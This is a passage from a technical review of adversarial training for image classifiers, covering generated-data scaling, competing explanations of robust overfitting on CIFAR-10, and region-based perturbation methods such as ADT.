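| ViT-L/2 | 302M | 50M, same generator | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
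| WRN-94-16 | over 267M | 300M, better again | 10,000 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302M | 50M | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.94% |

(Wu and colleagues give the last figure as 74.97% elsewhere in the paper.)

The number of images matters less than their quality. Going from one million to 100 million generated images added only 1.9 points, while switching to 50 million images from a better diffusion model added another 4.6. These rows come from different groups with somewhat different recipes, so the differences are approximate.

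Wu and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison, in which they trained a smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, for 1,000 epochs and changed only the share of generated images in the training data. They measured accuracy under PGD with 40 steps, a weaker test than AutoAttack.

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
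| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

More data raised robust accuracy by about 17 points. But clean accuracy rose by just as much, so a good part of the benefit came from reducing ordinary overfitting, which is common when transformers are trained on small datasets. On CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet starts from a much higher clean accuracy and has less to gain from more data.

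The bottom row of that table is odd if we take the "too little data" explanation literally. The network was trained only on generated images, yet it did as well as with any mixture of real and generated ones. The diffusion model had learned from CIFAR-10's training images, so its output added no new observations of the world. Training a generator on 50,000 images and then a classifier on its output is still an algorithm that takes 50,000 images as input. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound applies to every algorithm, so in their Gaussian model this two-step procedure could not beat it.

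Training on generated images works on CIFAR-10, so standard adversarial training was far from the limit of what the 50,000 photographs allow. The most likely reason is prior knowledge, as Schmidt and colleagues anticipated. A diffusion model's design favours plausible natural images, and training on its images passes this knowledge to the classifier. The classifier therefore did have too little data, although the dataset contained more useful information than standard training used.

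### How far more data could go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether scale alone could solve the problem. They trained Wide ResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generator settings of very different quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

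$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of images. A, α and β are constants, while B and E depend on image quality. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images of that quality.

The most efficient way to use extra computing power is to enlarge the network and the dataset at similar rates, unless the images are poor. More poor images add little, so most of the extra computing power should then go to the network. Bartoldson and colleagues used these rules to train the WRN-94-16 in the table above on 300 million images.

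The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues tested people on attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy also levels off at about 90%. The perturbation had changed roughly 10% of attacked images so much that the original label no longer fitted. The trial was small, but it suggests that 100% is the wrong target at ε = 8/255.

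Even 90% is out of reach by scale alone. They estimate that matching people would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Their best network took a little over 10^21. The estimate extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude and assumes the method stays the same, so it is more useful as an argument for better methods than as a forecast. Wu and colleagues' transformer soon beat the WRN-94-16 by more than a percentage point, using a sixth as many generated images.

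### How much data explains

Robust test accuracy was 44% in 2018, 46 points below a ceiling of about 90%. Better training and larger networks recovered 16 of those points on the original images. Generated images, together with newer networks and longer training, recovered about 15 more, and about 15 remain. With the architecture fixed at WRN-70-16, generated images account for 10.6 points. A reasonable estimate is that data explains between a quarter and a third of the original shortfall.

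Schmidt and colleagues reported a gap of 50 points for a 2018 network at the end of training. Wu and colleagues do not report robust accuracy on training images, so their results do not show how large a gap remains, but it is probably much smaller. For their scaling study, Bartoldson and colleagues generated enough images to train nearly every network on each image only once, and a network can hardly memorise an image after one use. Such a network's robust accuracy is limited mostly because it has not yet learned to resist attacks on either training images or new ones.

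The late fall in robust accuracy also depends only partly on the amount of data. Adding images prevents it. Wu and colleagues tested the final checkpoint instead of stopping early, and ViT-L/2 gained 2.8 points when they extended training from 2,000 to 10,000 epochs. But CutMix also keeps robust accuracy flat without new photographs, and so does the SAM optimiser on some networks. The sample-size theorems cannot explain the timing either, because they compare learners with different amounts of data and do not consider training time. A network has the same training images at epoch 200 as at epoch 100, yet it is less robust at epoch 200. Scarce data makes the fall possible, but the cause has to be something the network learns from those images late in training.

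## Why does robust accuracy fall on test data while it rises on training data?

Researchers have offered at least seven explanations for robust overfitting. Some concern the training images and their labels, while others concern the features the network uses, its loss surface or the attack used in training. Most explanations come with a remedy, but nearly all the remedies work, so a remedy's success is only weak evidence for its explanation.

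### Features that only look reliable

In this literature, a feature is any property of an image that correlates with its class. A feature is robust if it keeps that correlation when an attacker perturbs the image, and non-robust if it doesn't. Adversarial training pushes the weight on non-robust features towards zero. Lee, Lee and Yoon (2020), in *Adversarial Vertex Mixup*, argue that it overshoots when there are few training images, and call this adversarial feature overfitting.

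The model has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and d + 1 features. One feature is robust, with mean y and little noise. The other d features are non-robust, each with mean ηy, where η is small, and a much larger standard deviation σ. When there are too few samples, c of these non-robust features look as reliable in the training data as the robust one. The classifier adds up the features with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Because the c misleading features are indistinguishable from the robust one in the training data, the classifier gives each of these c + 1 features the same weight a, and each of the remaining d − c features a weight b.

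On the training data, the score varies least when b = 0, and adversarial training moves b towards that value. On new data, the c misleading features are as noisy as the rest, and the variance of the score is about σ²(ca² + (d − c)b²). Minimising this while the weights still sum to 1 gives

$$b^{*}=\frac{c}{cd+2c+1},\qquad a^{*}=\frac{c+1}{cd+2c+1}$$

With d = 100 and c = 10, the best weights are nearly equal, at a = 0.0108 and b = 0.0098. Training instead ends at a = 0.091 and b = 0, which puts all the weight on eleven features, ten of them unreliable. This makes the variance on new data more than eight times its minimum. If b starts positive and shrinks during training, it passes its best value on the way to zero, which would explain why performance on new data first improves and then declines.

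Low variance does not guarantee high robust accuracy, though, because the average margin also matters. The weights sum to 1, so an L∞ attack lowers the margin by ε whatever the weights are. With η = 0.1 in the example, the average margin is 0.11 for the low-variance weights and 0.18 for the trained ones. The low-variance weights give higher robust accuracy only for ε below about 0.07, but the features are non-robust only for ε above 0.1. The model illustrates how training can overshoot, but it does not prove that overshooting lowers robust accuracy.

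Lee, Lee and Yoon suggest two remedies, softer labels and more varied ways of constructing adversarial examples. Their method, AVmixup, combines soft labels with points along a line through each clean image and its adversarial example, so its gains do not show whether variety alone would help.

### Labels that no longer fit

An attack can push an image towards another class, yet standard adversarial training still gives it the original one-hot label. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) treat this as mislabelling in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*. If the right label for a perturbed dog photograph is 90% dog and 10% other animals, labelling many such photographs as 100% dog has much the same effect as getting about a tenth of the labels wrong. Dong, Liu and Shang prove a lower bound on this noise. For small perturbations the bound grows with ε, which fits the finding that robust overfitting is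 slight when ε is small. The bound is also lower for images whose class is clear.

In one experiment, researchers attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using a network that was already robust, and then trained a new network on the fixed results in the ordinary way. At ε = 16/255, the new network clearly overfitted. Training on clean images, or on images with random Gaussian noise of size 80/255, did not cause overfitting. Overfitting therefore does not require an attacker that adapts during training, and perturbing images is not enough to cause it. But the effect was prominent only at fairly large ε, so it may not account for all of the fall in robust test accuracy at ε = 8/255.

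Wrong labels should also harm robust accuracy more than clean accuracy. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) found experimentally that error under PGD rose sharply as the share of wrong labels grew, while clean error rose much more slowly. This matches adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where clean error holds steady as robust error rises.

In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label, so a network could fit the training set only by memorising individual images. Adversarial training with TRADES still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the training set. Plain PGD training failed to converge, apparently because its gradients were unstable, but it succeeded when training started on clean images and gradually shifted to attacked ones. Networks of this size can therefore memorise attacked images whatever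 their labels.

Dong, Xu and colleagues propose that robust overfitting comes from memorising one-hot labels for images that lie close to a class boundary. When images were ranked by difficulty for two networks with different random starting weights, the rank correlation was 0.85 (1 would mean identical orderings), so difficulty depends mostly on the images rather than on the particular training run.

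Temporal ensembling, one remedy for this fall, keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each training image and penalises new predictions that stray from it. This discourages sudden confident predictions on images for which past predictions were long uncertain. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47.7% at the best checkpoint to 41.8% at the last with plain PGD training, but only from 50.6% to 49.6% with temporal ensembling.

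Ordinary label smoothing was much less effective, and robust test accuracy still fell from 49.0% to 44.4%. If one-hot labels were equally unsuitable for every image, smoothing every label by the same amount should have worked better.

### A minority of hard images

If particular training images cause the fall in robust test accuracy, removing them should help. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks misclassified them during training. Under adversarial training, robust test accuracy began to fall at epoch 100, just as robust accuracy on the hardest 10,000 training images began to rise. Accuracy on the easiest 10,000 hardly changed.

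They then trained with 10,000 images removed:

| Training images removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Easiest 10,000 | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Hardest 10,000 | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing the hardest fifth of the training set raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points, even though adversarial training usually benefits from more data. It also lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points, so the hard images do help the network classify clean images, but apparently not adversarial ones. Removing more than about a fifth of the images made robust accuracy start to decline again.

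Using only the hardest 10,000 training images, rather than the easiest 10,000, hurt adversarial training much more than ordinary training. Ordinary training reached 77.6% clean accuracy with the hard images and 78.5% with the easy ones. Adversarial training reached 39.6% robust accuracy with the easy images but only 8.7% with the hard ones, which is worse than guessing among ten classes.

Adversarially trained networks also reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the hardest 5,000 images when the training set included them, and 0% when it did not. This gap is partly expected, because the ranking selects images that networks tend to get wrong. Replacing the labels of those 5,000 images with random ones was a more informative test, and it barely changed robust test accuracy. If the original labels had been only slightly wrong, randomising them should have clearly lowered it. The network seems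 to memorise each of these images as a special case, and the correct label seems to help robustness little more than a random one.

The paper also includes a theorem that more hard images always mean lower robust accuracy. The theorem assumes that hard images contain no robust features, only non-robust ones and a "memorisation" feature that is robust during training but not afterwards. This assumption nearly implies the conclusion, so the evidence comes mainly from the experiments.

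Lee and colleagues recommend keeping hard images and smoothing each label in proportion to the image's difficulty. They compared this with uniform smoothing of the same average strength. Against a strong adaptive attack, a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD had 51.80% robust accuracy with one-hot labels, 51.99% with uniform smoothing and 54.03% with proportional smoothing. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from matching the smoothing to each image's difficulty. Lee and Chung's distillation experiments support this conclusion, since robust overfitting almost vanished when the teacher network was uncertain about the hardest images.

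### An imbalance after the learning rate drops

In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) report that robust test accuracy did not fall late in PGD training on CIFAR-10 if the learning rate never dropped, but began to fall immediately whenever they lowered the rate. Larger cuts made the fall worse. The researchers describe training as a game between an attacker and a trainer. At a high learning rate, the game is balanced because the attacker keeps finding perturbations that the network cannot learn to fit. A lower rate allows finer adjustments to the weights, and the network starts to memorise the perturbations.

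Memorising would hurt on new images by making them easier to attack. For example, PGD might add faint cat-like features to a photograph of a dog. Before the drop, the network classifies the photograph as a cat. After the drop, it memorises the photograph as a dog, and so learns that these particular cat-like features indicate a dog. A new photograph of a cat already contains such features. An attacker can strengthen them to make the network classify the cat as a dog, which is easier than adding real dog features.

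Wang and colleagues checked several consequences of this account. They saved attacked training images that the network misclassified at epoch 60 and tested later checkpoints on them. Later checkpoints classified fewer than 25% of these images correctly without a drop in the learning rate, but most of them after a drop. Successful attacks on test images also contained fewer and fewer features of the class that the network wrongly chose.

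The account predicts which mistakes will increase. If the network often mistook attacked dogs for cats in training before the drop, it should more often mistake attacked cats for dogs in testing afterwards. Wang and colleagues found this reversal across pairs of classes. The correlation between the training mistakes and the reversed test mistakes grew steadily after the drop, and stayed close to zero when there was no drop.

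ReBAT lowers the learning rate by a smaller factor and penalises the network when its predictions differ from those of a copy whose weights are a running average of the network's. A second version, ReBAT++, also uses a larger ε for the training attack after the learning rate drops. Both versions almost entirely remove the late fall in robust test accuracy.

Robust overfitting probably does not require a drop in the learning rate, however. Rice and colleagues saw it on SVHN before any drop. Dong, Liu and Shang trained on CIFAR-10 at a fixed learning rate, and the robust test error of a fairly large network still rose. It began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs, so they regard robust overfitting as the early part of a double descent over training time. In a medium-sized network the error rose and did not fall again, and in a small one it never rose. These runs were much longer than the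 200 epochs that Wang and colleagues normally used. A lower learning rate may only speed up memorising that would happen anyway.

### Features shared between classes

Wei and colleagues argue that late training discards useful features. Wheels help a network tell a car from a frog or a ship, but trucks have wheels too, so they also raise the score for "truck" on a picture of a car. Training with one-hot labels penalises any probability given to "truck" on that picture. Once the training loss is low, the network can reduce it further by ignoring wheels and relying on features that only cars have.

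To measure this, they attack the test images and record how much each feature in the network's last layer contributes to the score of the true class. They average these contributions within each class, compute the cosine similarity between each class's average and every other class's, and add up the positive values. With ten classes, the total is at most 90.

| Training ε | Similarity at epoch 10 | Similarity, best checkpoint | Similarity, last checkpoint |
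|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 |

At every ε, the total rises until the best checkpoint and then drops to about half its peak or less. It falls less at large ε because the network learned fewer shared features, which could explain why robust accuracy also falls by fewer points there. Wei and colleagues found the same decline on other datasets and in a vision transformer. The total declined little under adversarial distillation, whose soft labels can give some probability to "truck" for a picture of a car.

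They also give a three-class model in which each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two classes. Every feature that is present has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The training loss depends on whichever wrong class is closer to winning, and therefore on the weaker of the two shared features, whose mean is μ − σ/√π. An attack lowers the contribution of every feature by up to 2ε, once by weakening the evidence for the true class and once by strengthening the evidence for a rival. Training therefore drops the shared features when

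$$\varepsilon>\tfrac12\Big(\mu-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\Big)$$

but keeps each class's own feature for any ε below μ/2. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, training drops the shared features above ε = 0.36 and the others only above 0.5. Between these values, shared features would still help. Against any one rival class, a shared feature is a second independent piece of evidence, and giving it equal weight improves the ratio of signal to noise by a factor of √2.

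The training loss in this model is an average over the true distribution, so training and test data do not differ. The theorem explains why a loss might favour the wrong features, but not why robust accuracy rises on training images while it falls on test images. To explain this difference, Wei and colleagues add that the network also memorises its training images. Their evidence is mostly correlational, since they did not test a method that preserves shared features and changes nothing else.

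### A sharp loss surface

The min-max objective trains the network to keep a low loss when the pixels change, which flattens the loss with respect to the image. The loss can still be very sensitive to small changes in the weights, and researchers then call the loss surface sharp. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) measured sharpness by moving a network's weights in a random direction, generating new attacks on the training images, and recording how much the loss rose. Earlier studies had reused attacks made for the original weights, which underestimated the loss and hid the connection between sharpness and robustness.

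For a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the surface stayed flat until the best checkpoint at epoch 103, then grew sharper as the robust generalisation gap widened. By epoch 200, robust accuracy was 84% on training images and 43% on test images, a gap of 41 points. Across several training methods, those with flatter surfaces also had smaller gaps.

Flatness alone does not make a network robust. Of the methods compared, early stopping gave the flattest surface and the smallest gap, but not the highest robust test accuracy, because the network had reached only 60% robust accuracy on its training images.

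Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) attacks the weights as well as the images:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{v}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{x_i'\in B(x_i,\varepsilon)} L\big(f_{\theta+v}(x_i'),\,y_i\big)\qquad\text{with}\quad \|v_l\|\le\gamma\,\|\theta_l\|$$

Here v is the change to the weights, and γ limits its size in each layer l to a fraction of the size of that layer's weights. At each update, PGD perturbs a batch of images. One gradient step then shifts the weights by v in the direction that most raises the loss on the whole batch. The trainer computes the ordinary update at the shifted weights but applies it to the original weights.

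AWP nearly eliminates the late fall in robust accuracy. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, so does the SAM optimiser, which also favours flat loss surfaces. This is good evidence that sharpness contributes to the fall. Dong, Xu and colleagues found further support when they compared four measures of complexity on networks trained with true or random labels. Flatness with respect to the weights was the most reliable guide to the robust generalisation gap. By the other three measures, networks that had memorised random labels could appear simpler than networks trained on true ones.

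A later method is a less direct test. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023) recombines recent weight updates to minimise the robust loss on held-out images. On CIFAR-10 it reached 48.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 47.43% for early stopping, and its loss surface was flatter. But the method directly optimises robustness on held-out images, so the flatter surface may be only a by-product.

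Memorisation may explain the sharpness. A network probably needs finely tuned weights to memorise a few thousand difficult images, and a small change to those weights would raise the loss sharply. If so, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) works by making such memorisation harder.

### The wrong loss for the attacker

In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue that the fault lies in the training objective. The trainer wants to reduce the number of misclassified images, but a count has no useful gradient, so training minimises cross-entropy instead. This works for the trainer because cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error, so a low cross-entropy guarantees a low error. But an attacker can raise cross-entropy without causing any errors.

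An attacker maximising cross-entropy can choose a perturbation that leaves the network's answer correct over one that makes it wrong. For example, in a ten-class problem, one perturbation of an image might lead the network to give the true class 11%, one other class 9% and the other eight 10% each. The answer is still correct, and the cross-entropy is 2.21. If a second perturbation leads the network to give the true class 49% and a wrong class 51%, the answer is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71.

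Robey and colleagues therefore give the attacker and the trainer different objectives, which makes the game between them non-zero-sum. For each wrong class, their attack, BETA, searches for the perturbation that most raises that class's logit above the true class's logit. It then keeps the most successful of these perturbations, and the trainer minimises cross-entropy on the perturbed image as usual. With ten classes, this requires nine attacks per image.

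Training with ten-step BETA almost eliminated the fall in robust accuracy. Under a 40-step PGD attack, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained with ordinary PGD fell from 45.9% at its best checkpoint to 39.5% at its last, while that of a BETA-trained one fell from 45.2% to 45.0%. Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting comes from using the wrong surrogate loss, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* repeats the claim.

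The evidence does not support such a strong conclusion. Temporal ensembling, AWP and ReBAT remove most or all of the fall in robust test accuracy, while their attackers still maximise cross-entropy or something close to it. The new objective guarantees a better attack on the training images, but this has no bearing on whether the resulting robustness carries over to new images. BETA training also did not raise peak robust accuracy. Against APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, the best checkpoints reached 44.3% when trained with ten-step BETA and 44.4% when trained with PGD.

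The size of the fall is also uncertain. The last PGD-trained checkpoint had 42.6% robust accuracy under APGD and 39.5% under plain PGD, although APGD is normally the stronger attack. Under APGD, robust accuracy fell by only 1.7 points during ordinary PGD training.

### Which explanations actually compete

Wang and colleagues tested several remedies in one set of experiments on CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with the best checkpoint chosen on held-out images.

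| Method | PreActResNet-18, best | PreActResNet-18, last | WRN-34-10, best | WRN-34-10, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.51% | 42.31% | 51.94% | 45.87% |
| Weight averaging | 49.89% | 43.83% | 52.65% | 46.34% |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.12% | 49.09% | 52.88% | 50.56% |
| AWP | 50.09% | 49.85% | 53.32% | 53.38% |
| ReBAT | 51.13% | 51.22% | 54.78% | 54.80% |

Temporal ensembling targets labels, AWP targets sharpness, and ReBAT targets the balance between attacker and trainer. On the smaller network, their final robust test accuracies are within about two points of one another and at least 6.8 points above that of plain PGD training. All three make it harder for the network to fit the most difficult training images late in training.

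Several of the explanations probably describe the same process. Some images are hard to classify robustly, and the attack pushes them towards another class, but the one-hot label sets the training target at full confidence in the original class. The network can reach that target only by memorising the images, which ties features of one class to the label of another and leaves the weights finely tuned. Mislabelling, hard images, false associations between features and classes, and a sharp loss surface would all be parts of this process. The direct evidence for this is good, because robust accuracy rises when hard images are removed or when their labels specifically are softened.

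The explanations differ more clearly for large perturbations. If mislabelling alone caused robust overfitting, the overfitting should keep getting worse as ε grows. Wang and colleagues found that it peaked at around 10/255 and then eased, which they attribute to perturbations too strong to memorise. Wei and colleagues' results make the disagreement milder, since the fall in their experiments was a nearly constant share of peak robust accuracy from 8/255 to 16/255.

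The explanations also disagree about whether the network loses good features or gains bad ones. Adversarial feature overfitting and the shared-feature account both involve a loss, whereas Wang and colleagues describe harmful associations that the network did not have before. Researchers could distinguish between these accounts by removing the hard images before the learning rate drops and tracking Wei and colleagues' similarity total. If one-hot labels on all images drive out shared features, the total should still collapse. If the total and robust accuracy both stay high, memorising the hard images is the more likely cause of both declines.

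A similar experiment could test the claim about the surrogate loss by checking whether a BETA-trained network fits the hardest training images under attack. If it does and still loses no robustness on new images, then memorising those images is harmless and the choice of loss matters more than most of the other explanations imply. If it does not fit them, BETA is another way of preventing memorisation.

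### Would more varied perturbations help?

Adversarial feature overfitting gives the most explicit reason to expect regional adversarial training to help. Lee, Lee and Yoon write that more diverse adversarial examples may be a fundamental solution to poor robust generalisation. In their model, though, some features look reliable because there are too few images. More perturbations of the same images would help only if they disturbed those misleading features more than PGD already does.

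The imbalance account suggests that regional adversarial training could reduce this fall if it strengthens the attacker. Perturbations that vary more between epochs should be harder to memorise, which would strengthen the attacker. But Wang and colleagues restored the balance with a larger ε, whereas a region-based method samples many points that are weaker than the worst-case one, and training on these could weaken the attacker overall.

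If mislabelling is the cause, more varied perturbations don't help in themselves. Ten perturbed copies of a dog photograph, all labelled "100% dog", repeat the same mistake ten times. Sampling could still help indirectly, because points closer to the clean image fit the original label better, and a method can soften the labels of points further out.

The hard-image experiments are discouraging for the same reason. If an image has no robust features, no choice of perturbations around it will supply any, and it would be better to give the image less weight or a softer label in training. The shared-feature account is also a reason to use softer labels, because a one-hot label on a picture of a car penalises the network for linking wheels to any other class, wherever in the ε-ball the picture lies.

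The sharpness explanation gives no particular reason to vary the images, because AWP works by perturbing the weights. If the surrogate-loss explanation is right, the remedy is a more accurate search for the single worst point, which is nearly the opposite of sampling a region.

The evidence for soft labels is therefore much broader than the evidence for varied perturbations. A fair test of RAT's sampling must compare RAT with a method that softens labels to the same degree but trains on only one perturbation per image.

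## Why train on a region of perturbations instead of the worst one?

Standard adversarial training uses one PGD run per image, which usually ends at a local maximum of the loss. Another attack may end elsewhere in the ε-ball. Dong and colleagues, who proposed ADT, argue that a network can fit the pattern of one attack's perturbations but fail against other attacks. *Survival of the Fittest Perturbations*, by Dong, Yu and colleagues (2024), likewise attributes poor generalisation to overfitting on isolated adversarial examples.

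Catastrophic overfitting shows that this failure happens when the training attack is weak. Dong and colleagues saw it too, when a network trained with a form of FGSM had 0.1% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. Feature scattering, another training method, had a milder version of the problem. But they acknowledge that PGD training does not have it. Their PGD-trained network had 50.0% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 48.3% under six attacks combined.

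### Do PGD's restarts cluster together?

Dong and colleagues argue that restarting PGD from several random points adds little variety because the results probably lie close together. They cite *Diversity Can Be Transferred* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020), which measured variety in the network's logits instead of in pixels. For a robust CIFAR-10 network, random starting points around an image gave logits only 0.38 apart on average, and taking two PGD steps from each raised this to 0.43. The paper's alternative is to pick a random direction for the logits and take two gradient steps that move them that way, which gave an average distance of 6.41.

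Those figures describe the start of an attack. For finished attacks, Dong and colleagues measured L2 distances between perturbations of the same image, using 100 test images and a network without adversarial training. PGD's perturbations were 1.56 apart on average, and samples from ADT's learned distribution were 1.95 apart. Two uniformly random points in a CIFAR-10 ball of radius 8/255 are about 1.42 apart, and two random corners are about 2.46 apart. Corners are probably the fairer comparison because PGD pushes many values to the limit. By that standard, both PGD's and ADT's perturbations cluster somewhat.

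Mądry and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from similar distances. They restarted PGD many times and found maxima about as far apart as random points in the ball, at angles close to 90°. The loss at these maxima was nearly the same, even over 100,000 restarts. This suggests that the loss at any one of them is a good estimate of the worst loss, although training on one may not protect against the others.

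### The average loss cannot exceed the maximum

The main objection to training on a region is a simple inequality. For any distribution p of perturbations δ inside the ε-ball,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p}\big[L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big]\ \le\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)$$

A network with a low loss at the true worst point therefore has a low loss everywhere else in the ball, and further points add nothing. A low average gives no such guarantee. Suppose that the ball contained only five perturbations, with these invented losses:

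| Perturbation | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Maximum | 1.40 | 0.65 |

A cross-entropy below 0.69 means the true class has more than half the probability, so network B classifies all five correctly. Network A gives the true class only 25% on the fifth perturbation and may well misclassify it. Training on the plain average would treat the two networks as equally good.

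### When the attack misses the worst point

The guarantee depends on finding the true maximum. Wang, Gao and Xie (2024), in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, point out that this is NP-hard for neural networks, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. If PGD stops at network A's third perturbation, where the loss is higher than at its neighbours, the network looks safe and training never uses the fifth. An average over all five would at least include it.

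PGD seems to miss fairly little on real networks. Tashiro and colleagues attacked the robust CIFAR-10 network released by Mądry and colleagues, running PGD 20 times per image. Robust accuracy was 46.06% with random starting points, 44.45% with their more varied ones and the same amount of computation, and 44.00% with more steps. The ordinary attack therefore missed a successful perturbation for about 2% of the test images. Training relies on a single run of perhaps seven steps, so it must miss more.

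A better search for the worst point would also fix missed maxima, without training on a region. BETA's more accurate search did not raise peak robust accuracy, so missed maxima are probably not what limits PGD training.

### When several points are equally bad

*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang et al., 2023) compared the perturbations that different attacks find for 500 ImageNet photographs. Changing only the loss or the optimiser changed how the perturbation was spread over the pixels. Combining attacks gave a lower robust accuracy than any single attack.

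They explain this with geometry. If ε is larger than the distance from an image to the nearest class boundary, part of the ball lies on the wrong side of that boundary. When the loss only counts errors, every point in that part has the maximum loss. Cross-entropy breaks many of these ties, but it can still have several maxima of nearly equal height. Liang and colleagues suspect that there may be infinitely many perturbation patterns, in which case no sample could include them all.

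When several perturbations tie for worst, the weight update can also raise the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem gives an ordinary gradient for this loss only where there is a single worst perturbation. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a step computed at one of the worst perturbations raises the loss, whatever the learning rate.

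For example, suppose a network has two weights, and two perturbations each give a loss of 1.0. Let the gradients of these losses with respect to the weights be (2, 1) and (−1, 1). A step against the first gradient, with a step size of 0.1, lowers the first loss to 0.5 but raises the second to 1.1, so the worst loss rises. A step against the average gradient, (0.5, 1), with the same step size lowers the losses to 0.8 and 0.95.

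Latorre and colleagues search for a direction that works for several adversarial examples at once. With their method, robustness on CIFAR-10 rose faster early in training and was more stable than with PGD. However, PGD training did better on networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, which are standard parts of image classifiers, and they say that current theory cannot explain why. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) adapts their approach to language tasks.

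### A smoother loss as regularisation

Even a perfect search would find the worst points only around training images. Training on a region might help on new images by making the training loss smoother. When the weights change slightly, the worst point can jump to another part of the perturbation ball, changing the gradient abruptly. The average gradient over many points changes more gradually.

*Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) connects this lack of smoothness to robust overfitting, using stability, a measure of how much the trained network depends on any one training example. Its bounds suggest that over a long run of T updates, robust test accuracy falls at a rate between ε√T and εT. Only this argument for a region directly concerns the robust generalisation gap, but the bounds do not show that averaging over perturbations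 would close it.

### How ADT keeps its distribution from collapsing

In ADT, the attacker chooses the distribution with the highest average loss for each image, and the trainer then lowers that average. By the inequality above, the attacker can do no better than put all the probability on the worst point, which turns ADT back into standard adversarial training. Dong and colleagues prevent this by adding a reward for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

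$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{p_i}\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_i}\big[L(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i)\big]+\lambda H(p_i)\Big\}$$

H is the entropy and λ sets its weight. Wang, Gao and Xie study a closely related objective and show that the best distribution has a simple form, with each point's probability proportional to exp(loss/λ). For network A in the table, this gives:

| λ | Probability of the worst perturbation | Average loss |
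|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 1.40 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.81 |
| Very large | 20% | 0.60 |

A small λ gives nearly the worst-case perturbation, while a very large one gives uniform random noise, which is a poor defence. Wang, Gao and Xie also analyse the entropy term when ε and λ are both small. If λ is much smaller than ε, training acts like ordinary training with a penalty of ε times the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels. If λ is much larger than ε, the penalty under an L∞ limit becomes ε²/(6λ) times the sum of the squared values, which still flattens the loss around each image but is far weaker.

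Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization*, sample directly from a distribution of this kind by adding random noise to each gradient step of the attack. They report 57.23% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, compared with another group's published 56.8% for PGD training with early stopping. The 0.4-point difference is too small to show which method is more robust.

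### The tanh-Gaussian and the training loop

Dong and colleagues instead choose a family of distributions that is easy to adjust. In their main version, the perturbation is

$$\delta=\varepsilon\cdot\tanh(\mu+\sigma r),\qquad r\sim\mathcal N(0,1)\ \text{for each pixel value}$$

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so every sample stays inside the ε-ball without clipping. If one pixel value has μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, and ε is 8 brightness levels, then r = −1, 0 and 1 give shifts of 3.7, 6.1 and 7.2 levels. A CIFAR-10 image needs 3,072 values each of μ and σ.

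For each batch of training images, the procedure is:

1. Set starting values of μ and σ for every image.
2. Draw five samples of r per image and compute the resulting perturbations.
3. Use the gradients of the loss and the entropy to move μ and σ towards a higher objective.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been seven updates of μ and σ.
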